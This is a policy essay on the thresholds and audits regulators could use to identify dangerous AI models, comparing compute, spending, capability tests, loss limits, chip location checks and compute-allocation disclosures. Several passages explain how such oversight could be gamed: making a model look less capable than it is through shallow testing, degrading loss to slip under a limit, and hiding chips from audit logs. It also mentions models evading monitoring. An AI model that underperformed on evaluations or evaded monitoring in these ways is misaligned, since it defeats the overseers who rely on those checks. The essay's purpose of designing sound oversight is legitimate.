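In their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues objected to thresholds based on general features of a developer, such as its headcount. Some important AI developers are small, while many large companies in other industries are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude a supermarket chain that spends little on training models, but it would still miss a small, efficient laboratory.

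Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the two approaches. Its proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Unlike California's revenue test, this one would cover a company with no sales but a large research budget.

The spending limit is high, though. A start-up with no product and a $900 million research budget would be exempt. If it spent half that budget renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times Anthropic's compute threshold.

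### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are a much more direct measure of danger than training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. Some developers decide in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

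A test like this could catch a small model that learned from a larger one, regardless of who owned the chips. But it can only happen after a developer has trained the model, and by then someone could have stolen the weights.

Good tests are also slow. Suppose 30% of 40 people succeed at the simulation without the model, and 45% of another 40 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the model might have made no difference. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 160 people in each group.

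Automated benchmarks cost less but soon become too easy for new models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has this problem with tests of AI research skills. A single index built from many benchmarks stays useful for longer because testers can keep adding harder ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government use such an index and keep some of the questions private so that companies can't train for them.

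Developers now run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic's proposal would require at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of a developer's tests and risk reports. The evaluator would need good access to the model, because a developer could make the model look less capable than it is by not testing it thoroughly. A cloud provider that only rents out the chips wouldn't have that access, so it couldn't help with the review.

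### A limit on pre-training loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by another measure, how well they predict text after pre-training. Developers would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and would cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

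The measure is called loss. A tester shows the model text it hasn't seen before and records the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

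A loss threshold would address the biggest weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a developer can fall below it by finding a more efficient training method. If a new method gets the same result with a sixth of the operations, training compute falls but loss doesn't rise. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop at the limit.

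Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

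| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

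His second drawback is that a developer could easily make the number worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version also works. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test and that it would otherwise have predicted with near certainty. That adds about 0.14 (0.01 × 13.8) to its loss. Only about 0.03 separates GPT-4.5 from o3, although OpenAI's scale may use different units.

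Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of unintended behaviour may be greater. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

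Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. Lorica notes that Anthropic has the same concern. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because even a temporary slowdown gives more time.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build one shared test, but Pachocki doesn't say who would judge the results. The outside body would also need access to each model as it stood before reinforcement learning, a version companies rarely release. Loss would be a useful early warning for an auditor already inside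 the company, but it is too easy to manipulate to be the only test of who owes a legal duty.

Kaplan would rather track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures.

### Checks built into chips

Location verification depends on the speed of light. An AI chip can hold a secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

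greatest possible distance = 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,200 km away. It could be in Jakarta but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key and answering from another machine.

Location verification is the chip-level check closest to general use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could verify a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

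Location checks would help against smuggling, but not against remote access, the problem behind the November rule. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have passed every check because they were in Jakarta, where the seller said they were. The bill also covers only exports, so it wouldn't help a regulator find a cluster in Texas.

Other proposed features would be more useful for counting compute. A chip could keep a signed record of its operations, and an auditor could add up the records from every chip a developer used, whether owned or rented. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, which would let an official halt a run without the owner's help. Both features are much further from use than location checks, and any that need new hardware wouldn't affect the roughly 20 million leading AI chips that already exist.

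Remote off switches would be dangerous if a hacker or a hostile government gained control of them. Nvidia opposes building them, and its customers abroad are already suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden controls. A passive meter would be easier to defend than a switch, though buyers would have to trust that it had no other function.

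### Auditing how developers divide their compute

A developer knows what each of its chips is doing, wherever the chip is. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish a summary of this information and let outsiders check it. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, and both have written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants such a slowdown.

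Each company would log every job, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and details such as the code and data. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the share of compute used by each group, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen jobs from the second group. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

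In Dean and Larsen's example, a company under no restrictions uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, including 2% used to serve customers whose conversations later become training data. Under a slowdown, the share used to improve capabilities would fall to 20%, and 51% would go to serving customers.

The hardest part is separating safety work from capabilities work. A tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they consider missing such work worse than overcounting it. Lifland and colleagues avoid part of the problem with a rule that companies must spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety work and publish nearly all of the resulting code and findings.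 A company would then have little reason to label a valuable capabilities discovery as safety work, because its competitors could read it.

Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic scheme. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the compute a company uses, auditors could tell whether the company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers, but they couldn't rule out one secret training run. Six per cent of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 is about 71,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^25 operations in four days and 10^26 in about six weeks.

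A company could cheat by leaving some chips out of the log. For rented chips, an auditor could check for this by asking each cloud provider for its bills and comparing the totals with the log. Chips the company owns are harder to trace, though the auditor could look at purchase records and electricity meters.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. That is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Dean and Larsen would first put compute allocation figures in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move them into financial disclosures or a new law, so that a false figure would carry real penalties.

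### A developer with half its chips in the cloud

Suppose a developer owns 4,000 H100s and rents 2,000 more from each of two cloud providers. It trains a model on all 8,000 for 22 days at 40% of their peak speed, which takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Good data and careful reinforcement learning make the model excellent at breaking into computers. The developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $400 million a year on AI research.

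| Trigger or check | Would it catch this developer? | Who could confirm the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | No | The developer, or an auditor with its training records |
| Over $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI research | No | A financial auditor |
| Capability test | Yes, if somebody runs a good one | An independent evaluator with the model |
| Limit on pre-training loss | Perhaps, but it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning | An auditor with the model as it was before reinforcement learning |
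| Chip location | No | The chip maker |
| Audited compute disclosure | It would show the run but not how strong the model is | An auditor with the logs, the bills and access to the site |

Each of the two providers supplies a quarter of the compute and bills for just over a million chip-hours, worth about $2.6 million. Neither has any reason to think its customer is unusual. No outside company bills for the other half of the compute.

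An auditor who collected both bills and the purchase records would find about 4.2 million chip-hours. At full speed and 8-bit precision, the chips could have performed 3 × 10^25 operations in that time, three times the threshold. The auditor would therefore need the developer's records of the model's size and training data to confirm that training used fewer than 10^25 operations. This would show only that the developer was exempt, even though its model was dangerous.

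In the EU, the Commission could still use its power to designate the model, but nothing in these records would prompt it to look.

### A cheap filter and a closer test

A capability test is the only one of these measures that reliably catches this developer, but thoroughly testing every model in the world would be prohibitively expensive. A cheap first filter like the one Heim and Koessler proposed would avoid most of that cost, even if its threshold were set low.

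A company might have to file a short notice if it trained a model with more than 10^24 operations or spent more than $100 million a year on AI research. Either condition should be enough. Anthropic's proposal requires both a model that passes a compute threshold and a developer that passes a financial one. Requiring both makes sense before imposing heavy duties, but a first filter that did so would miss some developers. The developer in the example meets both of the lower conditions. A company that trains many small models meets the spending condition, even if it never does a large run.

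The notices would lead to a quick set of automated tests, and the models that did worryingly well would go to independent evaluators. The costs depend on figures that nobody knows yet, but suppose 300 models a year pass the filter, the quick tests cost $50,000 each, and a full evaluation costs $2 million. If one model in ten needs the full evaluation:

300 × $50,000 + 30 × $2 million = $75 million

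Fully evaluating all 300 models would cost $600 million. The quick tests cost less but will miss some dangerous models. If five of the 300 are dangerous and the tests catch 90% of them, they will miss one every two years on average.

Small developers would feel the cost most. Renting the chips for a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.7 million, so the quick tests would add only 3%, but a full evaluation would more than double the bill. A government that wants to set its filter this low should probably pay for the second stage, at least for small companies. That would also keep evaluators from depending on fees from the companies they judge.

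Money won't immediately produce enough qualified evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that governments and industry still need to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Until there are enough evaluators, officials will have to test fewer models or accept shallower tests. A developer that waits three months for an evaluator may also lose its lead to a competitor in a country that doesn't require tests.
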